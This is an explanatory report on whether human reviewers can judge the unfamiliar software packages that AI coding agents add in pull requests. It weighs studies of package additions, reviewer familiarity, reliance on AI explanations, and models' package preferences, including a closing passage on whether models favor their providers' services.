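# Oversight of AI coding agents that choose packages their reviewers do not know

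## How an agent adds a package and what the reviewer sees

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks by editing files and running tools. Given a bug report, it reads the project's code, changes it, runs the tests and usually proposes the change to the project's maintainers. Sometimes the change adds a package, which is someone else's published code that the project will download and run from then on. Language models train on text that covers a great many packages, probably far more than any one programmer has used. The worry is that a reviewer who has never heard of the package, and has no good way to judge it, will approve it anyway.

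### Packages and the files that list them

A package is reusable code with a name and numbered versions. Programmers publish packages in a registry, a public server from which others can download them by name. The registry for JavaScript is npm, and the one for Python is PyPI. Anyone with an account can publish on either, and no one reviews the code first. The standard library is reusable code that comes with the programming language, so it needs no registry.

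A project's maintainers list the packages they want in a manifest, such as `package.json` in JavaScript or `requirements.txt` in Python. The entries can be very short. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) gives the Python example `pandas<2.0`, which specifies any version of the data-analysis package pandas before 2.0. The packages in the manifest are the project's direct dependencies.

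Most packages need other packages, which the installer also fetches. These are called transitive dependencies, and nobody on the project picked them. For example, the date parser in dateutil, a Python package for handling dates, calls a function from another package, six, so installing dateutil also installs six.

A manifest that allows a range of versions and omits transitive dependencies does not determine exactly which package versions are installed. Many projects therefore keep a second file, the lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, npm writes this file automatically whenever it changes the manifest or the installed packages, and developers should store it with the code so that everyone installs an identical set. A twenty-line manifest can have a lockfile of several thousand lines.

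### From task to pull request

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, a change normally reaches a project through a pull request, a proposed change that other people can examine before somebody merges it. They mostly examine the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes, with a little of the surrounding text. Reading and judging the diff is called code review. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make: comment, approve, or request changes.

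GitHub's agent, Copilot, prepares a pull request in a temporary computing environment, where it can explore and edit the code and run tests. It can also work out which packages the project needs and install them by trial and error, a process that GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* calls "slow and unreliable". The reviewer sees the pull request and can also read a log of the session. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own work, and GitHub requires a human to review and merge the drafts it opens. How much the reviewer can tell from the diff depends a good deal on what the agent chose.

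### One repair, three ways to make it

ISO 8601 is the international standard for writing dates and times as text. A timestamp in this format looks like `2011-11-04T00:05:23Z`, where the T separates the date from the time and the Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time. Suppose a Python program has to read these timestamps, but its tests for reading them fail, and a maintainer asks an agent to fix it.

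The task comes from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a test of how well agents choose packages. In the paper's version, the project already has dateutil, and the instructions forbid new dependencies. An agent passes if its repair calls dateutil's `isoparse` function, and fails if it adds a parsing package or writes its own parser. If new dependencies were allowed, an agent could make the tests pass by using what the project already has, the standard library, or a new package.

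An agent may use a library the project already has. Many older Python projects probably have dateutil for parsing ISO 8601 dates, because Python's documentation used to recommend its `isoparse` function to anyone who needed a fuller parser. That recommendation was removed in 2022, when *gh-80010* (Ganssle, 2022) expanded the range of formats Python could parse without a third-party library. If the agent uses `isoparse`, the reviewer sees perhaps two changed lines, one that imports the function and one that calls it. The manifest and lockfile don't change, so the diff doesn't show that dateutil is already a dependency. A regular contributor probably knows that it is, and anyone else can check the manifest.

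Using `datetime.fromisoformat` from the standard library also takes only a small diff. Python's documentation lists a few formats that the function cannot read, such as a year and month with no day, but it can read the timestamp above. Before Python 3.11, however, it read only the formats that Python's own date-writing functions produce, which do not include a final Z. A repair can therefore pass every test in the agent's environment, on a recent Python, and break for a user on an older one. The diff does not show this risk. To judge it, a reviewer needs to know which Python versions the project promises to support, but the project's own reviewers are the people most likely to know that.

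Now suppose the agent adds a date-parsing package that nobody on the project has used. The manifest gains one line, with a name and perhaps a version number. The code gains an import and a call, which looks about as sensible as the earlier call to `isoparse`. If the project keeps a lockfile, it gains entries for the new package and its dependencies. The package's own code stays in the registry and does not appear in the diff.

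The reviewer may not see the lockfile entries either. GitHub classifies files with a program called Linguist. According to RubyDoc.info's *Class: Linguist::Generated*, Linguist treats the lockfiles of npm and several Python tools as generated files, which are hidden in diffs unless the reviewer chooses to open them. A comment in the program describes one kind of lockfile as "not meant for humans in pull requests", though npm lists readable diffs among the purposes of its lockfile.

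All three repairs make the failing tests pass, at least in the agent's environment. Singla and colleagues see a difficulty in judging agents by tests alone, because a new package can duplicate something the project already has, or violate a company's rules about suppliers, without affecting the test results. They add that developers rarely keep a structured record of the alternatives they considered. The reviewer of the new date package cannot tell from the manifest line whether the agent tried dateutil and found it inadequate, or never noticed that it was there.

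GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* describes a second view of the change, organized by package, which the reviewer opens with a button above the manifest or lockfile. This view shows the age of the release, how many projects depend on the package, its license if GitHub has it on record, and any known vulnerabilities, with the most severe at the top. According to an older GitHub page, *About dependency review*, the view also includes transitive dependencies from the lockfile. It is available for public repositories, but an organization on GitHub's Team plan needs to enable Code Security, a GitHub security product.

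A reviewer who opens the view might learn that the release is four years old and that eleven other projects use it, which is a fair reason to ask the agent about the package. But the view doesn't show who maintains the package, how well it handles unusual dates, or whether the project needed it. The absence of a warning means only that the database lists no known vulnerability for that version.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* sets out a review routine of about ten minutes. The reviewer scans the list of files, checks that the agent has not weakened the project's automatic checks, searches for new helper functions that duplicate old ones, and spends three minutes tracing one important path through the code. The reviewer spends the last two minutes checking security boundaries and asking for a test that would have caught the original bug. No step deals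 with a new package. The search for duplicates comes closest, and a reviewer who extended it to packages might well find dateutil. The routine is one company's advice and provides little evidence of how long real reviews take.

### The argument in five premises

The case of the unfamiliar date package generalizes into an argument:

1. Agents know more packages than their reviewers do.
2. Agents put packages that their reviewers do not know into projects.
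3. A reviewer who does not know a package cannot judge it in the time available.
4. Such a reviewer tends to approve the package rather than investigate or refuse it.
5. Poor choices therefore get through review more often.

The last line is the conclusion, but this report also treats it as an empirical premise like the others because researchers can test it directly. Each step in the argument depends on the earlier ones, so if agents hardly ever add unfamiliar packages, it matters much less how reviewers would treat one.

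Here, an agent knows a package if its underlying model can name the package and write working code that uses it. Reviewer familiarity means whatever a reviewer already knows that helps in deciding whether the project should use the package. These are different kinds of knowledge, since a model could write flawless calls to a package that its maintainers abandoned years ago. To compare what models and reviewers know, researchers could test models on packages drawn at random from a registry, and use surveys or past work to find out which packages developers have used. Counting the names a model can produce would overstate its knowledge, because models also name packages that do not exist, an error known as package hallucination. Even if models turned out not to know more packages than reviewers, the concern could remain, because it only requires that agents know some packages their reviewers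 do not.

Evidence on whether agents add unfamiliar packages to projects has to come from changes they proposed. Twist and Zhang read both the import lines in the code and the additions to manifests, because an import may use a package that the project already had. They exclude lockfiles because those mostly list code that the project never calls directly. Such counts can show which packages agents add and how often, but not whether a reviewer knew them. Someone would have to look up the reviewer to find that out, for instance by checking whether they had worked on other projects with the same package. If agents rarely added packages, or added mostly well-known ones, that would be evidence against the premise that they choose packages their reviewers do not know, however much the models know.

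Much of this evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories by August 1, 2025. Studies that need the diffs and review comments use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity).

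Two features of that subset limit how well its results generalize. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex opened 21,799 of the pull requests, so an average over all five agents mostly reflects Codex. The pull requests also date only from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Agents have improved a great deal since then and may now choose packages differently.

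The claim that reviewers cannot adequately judge packages they do not know should be tested with an experiment. Researchers could give developers a fixed time to judge packages that others had already evaluated, and compare developers who had used each package with those who had not. If those new to a package did nearly as well after opening something like GitHub's dependency view, familiarity would matter less than the claim assumes. Data on how long real reviews take would also help, but only if compared with an estimate of how long a proper check takes.

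A reviewer who cannot judge the date package can still ask why the agent passed over dateutil, spend an hour reading the package's code, or reject it. If review records showed that new packages drew noticeably more comments, delays and rejections than other changes, that would count against the idea that reviewers rubber-stamp them, meaning that they approve them in a way that hardly depends on whether the change is sound. Quick approvals are harder to interpret, because a sound change deserves one. To tell whether they are rubber-stamping, someone would have to know from another source which changes were sound.

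Testing whether more poor choices get through requires a definition of "poor". A version clearly counts as poor if it had a publicly known vulnerability when the agent proposed it. It is much harder to judge whether a package was needless, and Singla and colleagues concede that such choices seldom have a single right answer. The comparison also has to isolate the effect of review. If merged changes from agents contained more poor packages than merged changes from people, reviewers might have let a larger share through, or agents might have proposed more while reviewers caught the same share. Telling these apart requires counting the poor choices that reviewers rejected as well as those they merged, and comparing reviewers who knew the package with reviewers who did not.

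## What a reviewer must know to judge a package

Suppose a new developer joins the project just as the agent proposes its obscure date package. She used the package in her last job and remembers that it sometimes swaps the day and the month without warning, which nobody else on the team knows. That memory is part of her reviewer familiarity. Familiarity includes only what a reviewer knows before the review starts, because the third premise is about limited time.

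### The parts of familiarity

Reviewers may know only some things about a package, and they probably know its name and reputation most often. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) reports a survey in which npm developers rated documentation, downloads and stars among the most important factors in choosing a package. A good reputation is evidence that the package works for many other people, but it is much weaker evidence that this project needs it.

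A reviewer who has used the package also knows how it handles unusual input and how much trouble its upgrades cause. The swapped dates are one example, and the new developer could hardly have learned about them from a download count.

Knowledge of the alternatives is unusual because a reviewer can have it without having heard of the package. A reviewer who remembers that the project already has dateutil can ask why the agent added something else. Reviewers sometimes use such knowledge when they review agents' work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code that the pull request had not touched, and found them in 6.5%. In one case, an agent had edited the documentation for a function, and the reviewer pointed out that a different version, defined elsewhere in the project, was the more common choice.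 Farrag's search program misses many references, so the real share is probably higher. But the program looked for items in the repository, such as functions and files, and comments that name an installed package could be much rarer.

Few developers read a package's code before they adopt it. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers, and only 24% said that they often review a package before adding or updating it. A reviewer who wants to read the code needs the copy that the maintainers uploaded to the registry, because the installer downloads that copy and it may differ from the one in their public repository. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) presents a tool that matches the changes between two uploaded versions to the changes recorded in the repository, then measures how much of the update went through code review. This helps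 a reviewer learn whether other people have looked at the code, but not what the code does.

Finally, a reviewer must know who maintains the package. Of the factors Hamer and colleagues asked about, respondents rated the reputation of contributors highest, and 51% said they often consider it. The researchers then tried to estimate reputation from records of who had worked with whom on the most downloaded Rust packages. Their measures explained at most 13% of the variation in how closely developers review a package.

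### Skill, trust and looking things up

An excellent Python programmer can read the date package faster than a beginner, but if neither has seen it before, both start out knowing nothing about it. A study of familiarity therefore has to compare people of similar skill, or its results may reflect general programming skill rather than knowledge of the package.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a package, and a person can trust a package a great deal while knowing nothing about it. A new developer might also know a date package better than her colleagues do but trust it less.

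A reviewer can make up for not knowing a package by looking it up, for instance in GitHub's dependency view. But she has to think of looking, and some of what she needs, such as why the team chose dateutil five years ago, isn't written down anywhere. Being able to look a package up also shouldn't count as familiarity, because then everyone with an internet connection would be familiar with every package, and no evidence could bear on whether agents choose packages their reviewers don't know.

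### Some awkward cases

Whether a reviewer knows a package well enough depends on what she has to decide. Suppose everyone on her team has used a popular package and knows its rivals, but nobody has read its code. Their experience, along with the thousands of other users who would probably complain if the package broke, is enough to judge whether it does its job. It is much less help in judging whether the newest release is safe. In March 2024, as Hamer and colleagues recount, malicious changes to xz-utils, a compression library that is part of many Linux distributions, introduced a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it. A reviewer who had happily used xz-utils for years would not have learned of the backdoor from that experience.

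A reviewer can read a short, obscure package in ten minutes, and may then understand its code better than that of any famous package she uses. The premise that reviewers can't judge unfamiliar packages is therefore false for packages like this one, or at least for what their code does. She still doesn't know who will fix the package next year. Reading it also takes up all ten minutes of GitHub's suggested review routine, so even she needs more time than the routine allows. The premise is most plausible for packages that are too large to read and too little used to have a reputation.

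A reviewer might also ask another AI about the package. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, notes that engineers can now ask an AI for information instead of reading documentation. The answer may be good, but it counts as looking something up because the reviewer did not already know it. If she cannot tell whether it is right, the two AI systems have in effect made the decision. The second model probably learned from much the same public text as the first and may share its mistakes. She would do better to ask for something she can check, such as a list of other date parsers or a date that this one parses incorrectly. What she remembers will count as familiarity the next time the package comes up.

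### What familiarity does for reviews of people's code

No published study appears to measure how well reviewers know the packages they approve. Hamer and colleagues came closest with a survey of developers' habits, but they did not test what anyone knew about a particular package. The nearest substitute is older research on how well reviewers know the files they review.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, and found that the main difficulty in reviewing a change was understanding it. Of the 873 programmers who answered their survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more detailed. The programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that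 requires the most understanding, followed closely by suggesting alternative solutions. Pointing out that dateutil would do the job is suggesting an alternative solution, so it is one of the things a reviewer with a shallow grasp of the change is least likely to manage.

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) studied about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. They trained a program to classify comments as useful or not useful, mostly by whether the programmer then changed the code next to the comment. Among reviewers who had reviewed a file before, 65% to 71% of comments were useful, compared with 32% to 37% among those seeing it for the first time. Having edited the file before made a smaller difference, between one and eleven percentage points depending on the project.

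The gap probably exaggerates how much worse first-time reviewers are. Comments containing words like "why" and "how" were more likely to be classed as "not useful". A newcomer who writes "why not dateutil?" may be asking the right question, but if the author answers it without changing any code, the program will tend to classify it as not useful. Newcomers to a file are also more often new to the company, and Bosu and colleagues found that new hires wrote fewer useful comments.

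Familiarity with a file comes quickly. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report that at Microsoft the useful share rises from 33% of comments on a first encounter with a part of the code to about 67% by the third review, and reaches the project's long-term average by the fourth. (Greiler worked on both studies and the data may overlap, so I would not count this as independent confirmation.)

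A project usually adds a given package only once, so the reviewer has to decide whether to accept it the first time she sees it. Any later look comes after the package is already in the project.

The diff shows a reviewer the changed lines in an unfamiliar file and none of the code in an unfamiliar package, which should make the package harder to judge. But a public package often has documentation and other users, and a file inside a company may have neither. There is also some evidence that unfamiliarity affects defects as well as review comments. Farrag summarizes a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found that the share of a module's reviewers without expertise in it was strongly related to the number of defects found after release.

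### How reviewers say they judge AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026). They recruited reviewers from AIDev repositories, other established open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

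About 65% of the reviewers said they start with less trust in AI-written changes than in people's. The researchers also asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve a change. For people's changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behavior, at 41%, but only 24% gave that answer for AI-written changes. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases was 29% for people's changes and 55% for AI-written ones. If part of a change remained uncertain and they could not verify it in time, 19% would block a person's change and 44% would block an AI's.

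The critical cases are hard to reason through for a new package because the code that handles them is not in the diff. A reviewer who holds to that standard has to read the package or refuse to approve it. If people behave as they say they do, the survey is evidence against the fourth premise, that reviewers tend to approve what they cannot judge. It has little effect on the third premise.

Respondents may not actually behave that way. They all saw the question about people's changes first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Review records, discussed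 later, are a better guide to approval than the survey or the experiment.

The survey contains little about packages in particular. Its question about familiarity with the part of the project being changed referred to the author or the person who prompted the AI, not the reviewer. In the free-text answers, 158 people described AI-written changes as harder to approve, and 43 of them mentioned needless complexity, duplication or maintenance. Unfamiliar dependencies fall into that category, but the paper doesn't count them separately.

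### Learning a package while an AI writes the code

A developer might become familiar with a package by working with an AI that uses it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, and half worked without AI. They all then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

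The group with AI did worse, averaging 50% against 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still substantial. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

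The quiz measured whether people understood Trio, not whether they could judge if a project should adopt it. Of the 52 developers, 38 had already used asyncio, the better-known alternative, and might have judged that sensibly whatever their score. The trial is still fairly direct evidence that a person can produce working code with a package and know rather little about it afterwards.

Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page and then answered twelve questions about their own code. Those with the agent built more accurate pages but scored much lower on the questions, even though the agent had shown them every edit as a diff to accept or reject and had summarized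 what it did. Students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better with either tool, which is why skill needs to be separated from familiarity. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but it is hard to see why a better one would make people read more carefully.

A reviewer can know code without having typed it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), two developers had written almost none of their session's code, but they moved as fast as the participants who had written everything by hand. Their team's shared instructions had forced the agent to use structures they already knew. Two people are a very small sample, but the example suggests that what the agent chooses may matter as much as who types the code.

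### When the agent explains its choice

One objection is that the reviewer doesn't need to know the package, because the agent can tell her about it. For example, an agent that looked at several date parsers before picking one could write down why it rejected dateutil, who maintains the package it chose, and when the last release came out. The reviewer could then read in two minutes what would have taken her an hour to find.

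The Trio trial offers some support for this. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant. Two participants who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86% on the quiz. Three who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, and four who asked only for code averaged 39%. The groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the ones who asked questions may just have been more interested. They also asked for their explanations, whereas a reviewer may skim past one that arrives in every pull request.

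People who make decisions with advice from an AI often rely on it too much. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), when the AI is wrong they do worse than they would have done alone. Explanations can reduce this overreliance, but *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that they help only to the extent that they let the person verify the advice. In the paper's example, if an AI merely reports that a maze has a way through, the person must believe it or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can check it at a glance.

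Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, none of which involved code review. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three showed an improvement, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known when they did so.

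Fok and Weld's argument applies quite well to the date package. Suppose the agent writes that dateutil cannot read some of the project's timestamps, and quotes one. The reviewer can test it with `isoparse` in a minute, but if the call fails, she learns only that `isoparse` cannot read that timestamp. Fok and Weld point out that a wrong path does not prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, someone who knew dateutil well might know of another function that works.

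Other claims are harder to check. If the agent writes that the package is well maintained, the reviewer can look at the release dates, but they don't show whether the maintainer will answer the next security report. If the agent writes that this is the best date parser available, she can check that only by comparing it with other parsers, which requires the knowledge of alternatives that the explanation was meant to replace. Some reviewers no longer rely on explanations at all. One told Rahman and colleagues, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," but a pull request that adds a new package doesn't include the package's code.

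## Whether agents choose packages their reviewers do not know

An agent's explanation of its choice matters only if the agent picks packages that reviewers need explained. Much of the evidence is reassuring, since agents seem to add packages less freely than people do and models tend to choose famous ones. But the two largest counts of added packages differ by a factor of about ten, and hardly any studies examine what a developer already knew.

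### What models know and what they pick

A model can know a package but rarely choose it, so counting its choices understates how many packages it knows. Amplifying, a company that measures which tools coding agents pick, ran Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, on small projects and asked it for features such as email without naming any product. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, the model Claude Fable 5 picked the email service Resend in 52% of its answers about email. It also mentioned Postmark, SendGrid, Amazon SES, Mailgun and Loops, and few developers have worked with all six. The model mentioned Celery, a Python package from 2009 for running jobs in the background, as an alternative or in passing in 59% of its answers about such jobs, but chose it in only 6%.

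Here, an agent knows a package if it can write working code with it, which is harder than naming it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) compares how often AI-written code works in different programming languages and frameworks. The code worked consistently more often with mainstream technologies than with niche or emerging ones. The same is probably true of packages.

If so, a model's lead over a reviewer should be widest for packages of middling popularity. Most Python developers know NumPy, the standard package for numerical work, while models have little public code to learn from for the many packages that hardly anyone uses. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) describes package use as a long tail, in which a few packages account for most of it. Thousands of packages between these extremes have a solid following. *A Study of LLMs'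 Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025. No reviewer has used more than a fraction of them. Models very plausibly know more of these packages than any one reviewer does, but no published test compares the two.

### How often agents add a package

Twist and Zhang searched 26,760 of the agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, covering TypeScript (combined with JavaScript), Python, Go and C#. The agent added an import of at least one library, including the standard library, in 29.5% of them, and an import of an external package in 21.8%. Only 345 pull requests, or 1.3%, added a new package to a manifest. At that rate, a team that reviews ten agent pull requests a day would see a new package about once every eight working days.

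Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add so few packages because they often have trouble installing them and resolving version conflicts. If so, agents could add more packages as they get better at both.

Singla and colleagues found far more additions in the same collection. They counted 53,277 changes that agents made to manifests in 33,596 pull requests. Of these changes, 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version updates. That is about 24,000 additions, or 0.71 per pull request, whereas Twist and Zhang found 2,128, or 0.08 per pull request.

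The studies differ in scope, which must explain part of the gap. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems, while Twist and Zhang left out about 6,800 pull requests from repositories in other languages. Twist and Zhang also assigned each repository to a single language, so they probably did not count a `package.json` in a mainly Python project. But if they caught nearly everything else, the pull requests they left out would have to contain more than three additions each, which is hard to believe.

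They may also have counted different things. Singla and colleagues count every change in a manifest as a decision. Large repositories often have several manifests, so adding one package to five of them could count as five additions, and moving an entry between files could count as a removal and an addition. Singla and colleagues also report the number of changes rather than the share of pull requests that contained one, so a few pull requests with many changes could account for much of the total.

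Twist and Zhang's results by language suggest that they may also have missed some additions:

| Language | Pull requests | Pull requests adding a package | Average packages added in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 (0.1%) | 10.6 |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 (2.8%) | 6.2 |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 (0.2%) | 12.7 |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 (6.1%) | 4.9 |

Nine pull requests out of 7,480 is oddly few for JavaScript and TypeScript, since projects in those languages typically rely on many small packages. It is also odd that each of the nine added more than ten packages.

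The format of the manifests might explain both. Every entry in a Python `requirements.txt` is a package, and a C# manifest labels each package as one. In `package.json`, a package looks much like the settings around it, and only a heading further up shows that it is a dependency. Go manifests usually group packages under a heading too. A diff shows only a few lines around each change, so it often leaves out the heading. A program that relied on the heading would miss most single additions and mainly catch new manifests, which list many packages at once.

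Neither paper tests this conjecture, but Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their program may miss cases where the diff gives too little context. They checked 100 diffs per language by hand, but a sample of that size may contain very few additions.

If the conjecture is right, Python and C# give the better estimate, and 3.5% of the pull requests in those two languages added a package. The average in those languages was still less than a third of Singla and colleagues' figure, at 0.20 additions per pull request. The rest of the gap is unexplained. Both teams have put their code online, so someone could run both programs on the same pull requests and read the cases where the results differ.

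Singla and colleagues also counted manifest changes in 6,618 pull requests that people opened in the same repositories. People averaged almost ten per pull request, compared with 1.6 for agents. The researchers point out that the people may have been doing different kinds of work. A few huge pull requests could also distort either average. Still, neither study gives any sign that agents add packages more freely than people do.

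### Which packages they add

The agents in Twist and Zhang's sample imported 3,988 different external packages, 2,495 of them in TypeScript. Most of these imports probably used packages the project already had, since 5,823 pull requests imported an external package but only 345 added one to a manifest. The imports came from 1,832 repositories, so there were about two different packages for every repository.

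The 2,128 additions included 1,119 different packages. Twist and Zhang trace much of this variety to a few pull requests that created entire new projects. Those pull requests may be the hardest to review, because the reviewer has to judge a whole manifest at once and has no earlier choices to compare it with.

Twist and Zhang also looked at the ten packages that agents added most often in each language, and concluded that additions lean toward testing and developer tools. This is clear in C#, where most of the top ten are for testing, and in TypeScript, where the list includes tools for formatting and building code. Testing and developer tools don't normally run in the finished product.

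This is less true of Python, which had more additions than the other three languages combined. Its list has one testing package, pytest, and others for web requests, data analysis and calling AI models. Nearly all ten are well known, but `openai-agents`, which agents added in 22 pull requests, was first released in March 2025. Many reviewers would not have used it by that summer.

The ten packages that agents added most often in Python account for only about a seventh of additions in that language. The rest are spread over more than 540 packages, which agents added about twice each on average. Any obscure choices would be among those, but the paper does not describe them. Across all four languages, agents specified a version for 75% of the packages they added, so in those cases a reviewer knows which release to look up.

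### Narrow tastes without a project

Models that write code outside any project choose from a much smaller range of packages. In the 2025 study of preferences, Twist and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks and asked them to use an external library of their choice. Each model answered each task three times, and none used more than 39 different libraries in total. The models used NumPy for 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. They used pandas, the data-analysis package, for 58% of all tasks, and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast.

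This is evidence against the second premise, because almost all Python reviewers must have heard of NumPy and pandas. But the tasks were narrow, and the reference solutions used only 34 different libraries, so a range of 39 may mostly reflect the tasks. The researchers also had the models write the first code for five new projects. When the project was a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, a newer one that had been growing much faster.

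Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow. The models used 47 different external packages between them. The median package had 6,962 stars on GitHub, 1,140 other projects depending on it, and a first release almost eight years earlier. Half of the packages were less popular than that, but a package can be well below the median and still be well known.

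Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. As Twist and colleagues note, coding agents appear to use a wider range of libraries, and the project itself is a likely reason. A model given only a task relies mostly on what is common in its training data, but an agent in a repository can read the existing imports and will tend to use the testing and logging packages the project already uses, even if few other projects use them. Across 1,832 repositories, this results in thousands of different packages.

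In Amplifying's experiments, Fable 5's most common pick differed between projects in 13 of 20 tool categories. For email, it usually picked Resend in an app built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, but in a Python project it usually wrote its own code to send the messages.

The 3,988 packages are weak evidence that agents choose packages their reviewers do not know, because an agent that follows the project closely will use packages the team already knows, even if those packages are rare elsewhere.

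### Writing the code instead

An agent can also avoid adding a package by writing the code itself, and newer Claude models seem to do this more often. In the first round of Amplifying's experiments, reported in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) wrote 100 open-ended requests such as "add user authentication". They ran the requests on four small new projects with three Claude models, three times each, and restored the project after every request. A second program, also running on Claude, read the 2,430 responses and identified the main tool in 2,073 of them. Custom code made up 12% of these picks, more than any single product.

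In the July report, Amplifying repeated the requests with two newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest share of custom code of the five models, at 11%, compared with 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The change was largest for caching, which means keeping a copy of data so the program can get it again quickly. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, whereas Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching picks. In one case, Fable 5 explained that the project ran as a single process and had no database, so a simple cache in memory would do until the project grew enough to need Redis, a popular data store.

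This trend goes against the second premise, since an agent that writes forty lines of its own adds no unfamiliar package, though it does give the reviewer more code to read. Agents may be inclined to write new code even when they don't need to. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents worked on the same repository over several turns. Their rate of reusing their own earlier code fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, although they had reread nearly all of it.

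When the newer models did pick a product, though, they often chose a more recent one. For database access in the Next.js project, Ong and Vikati found that Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its picks, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose a newer package, Drizzle, every time. For background jobs in Python, Sonnet 4.5 always chose Celery, and Opus 4.6 never did. Fable 5's most common choice there was ARQ, a lighter package, though this is based on only five picks. A reviewer who has used Celery for ten years may never have seen ARQ. This shift is the best evidence in these experiments for the second premise.

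The experiments have several weaknesses. They use small new projects, where the agent finds few packages to reuse and no history of earlier choices. Many of the picks are services, such as Stripe for payments, rather than packages. Ong and Vikati read 50 of the responses classed as custom code and judged about 80% to be clear cases, so the true share of custom code is probably somewhat lower than reported.

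Amplifying also sells tool vendors private versions of these measurements and advice on getting models to pick their products. It therefore benefits if vendors believe that agents' choices matter and can be changed. A rise in custom code is bad for those vendors, but it may also give them a reason to buy advice.

Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) is a larger commercial study, covering 16,893 sessions in 75 repositories. Armature discloses that it sells growth services to makers of developer tools. The study opens with a beginner and a senior engineer who each asked an agent for a database. Both agents recommended Neon, a database hosting service, and both users accepted. In Amplifying's experiments, Fable 5 mentioned Neon in a third of its database answers but never picked it. The results may depend a good deal on how the request is worded and which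 agent receives it.

### Choosing the provider's own products

Several companies that make models also sell cloud services, and a model might favor its own company's products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 Python programming scenarios, such as sending messages between programs, for which several companies offer comparable services. It compared ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three models that had no known ties to any of these companies.

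A model's score in each scenario was the share of its output that used its own provider's services, minus the average share for the three unaffiliated models using those same services. Its overall score was the average across all scenarios. The subtraction accounts for the fact that a service may be popular with every model. If every model uses Amazon's storage half the time, an Amazon model that does the same scores zero.

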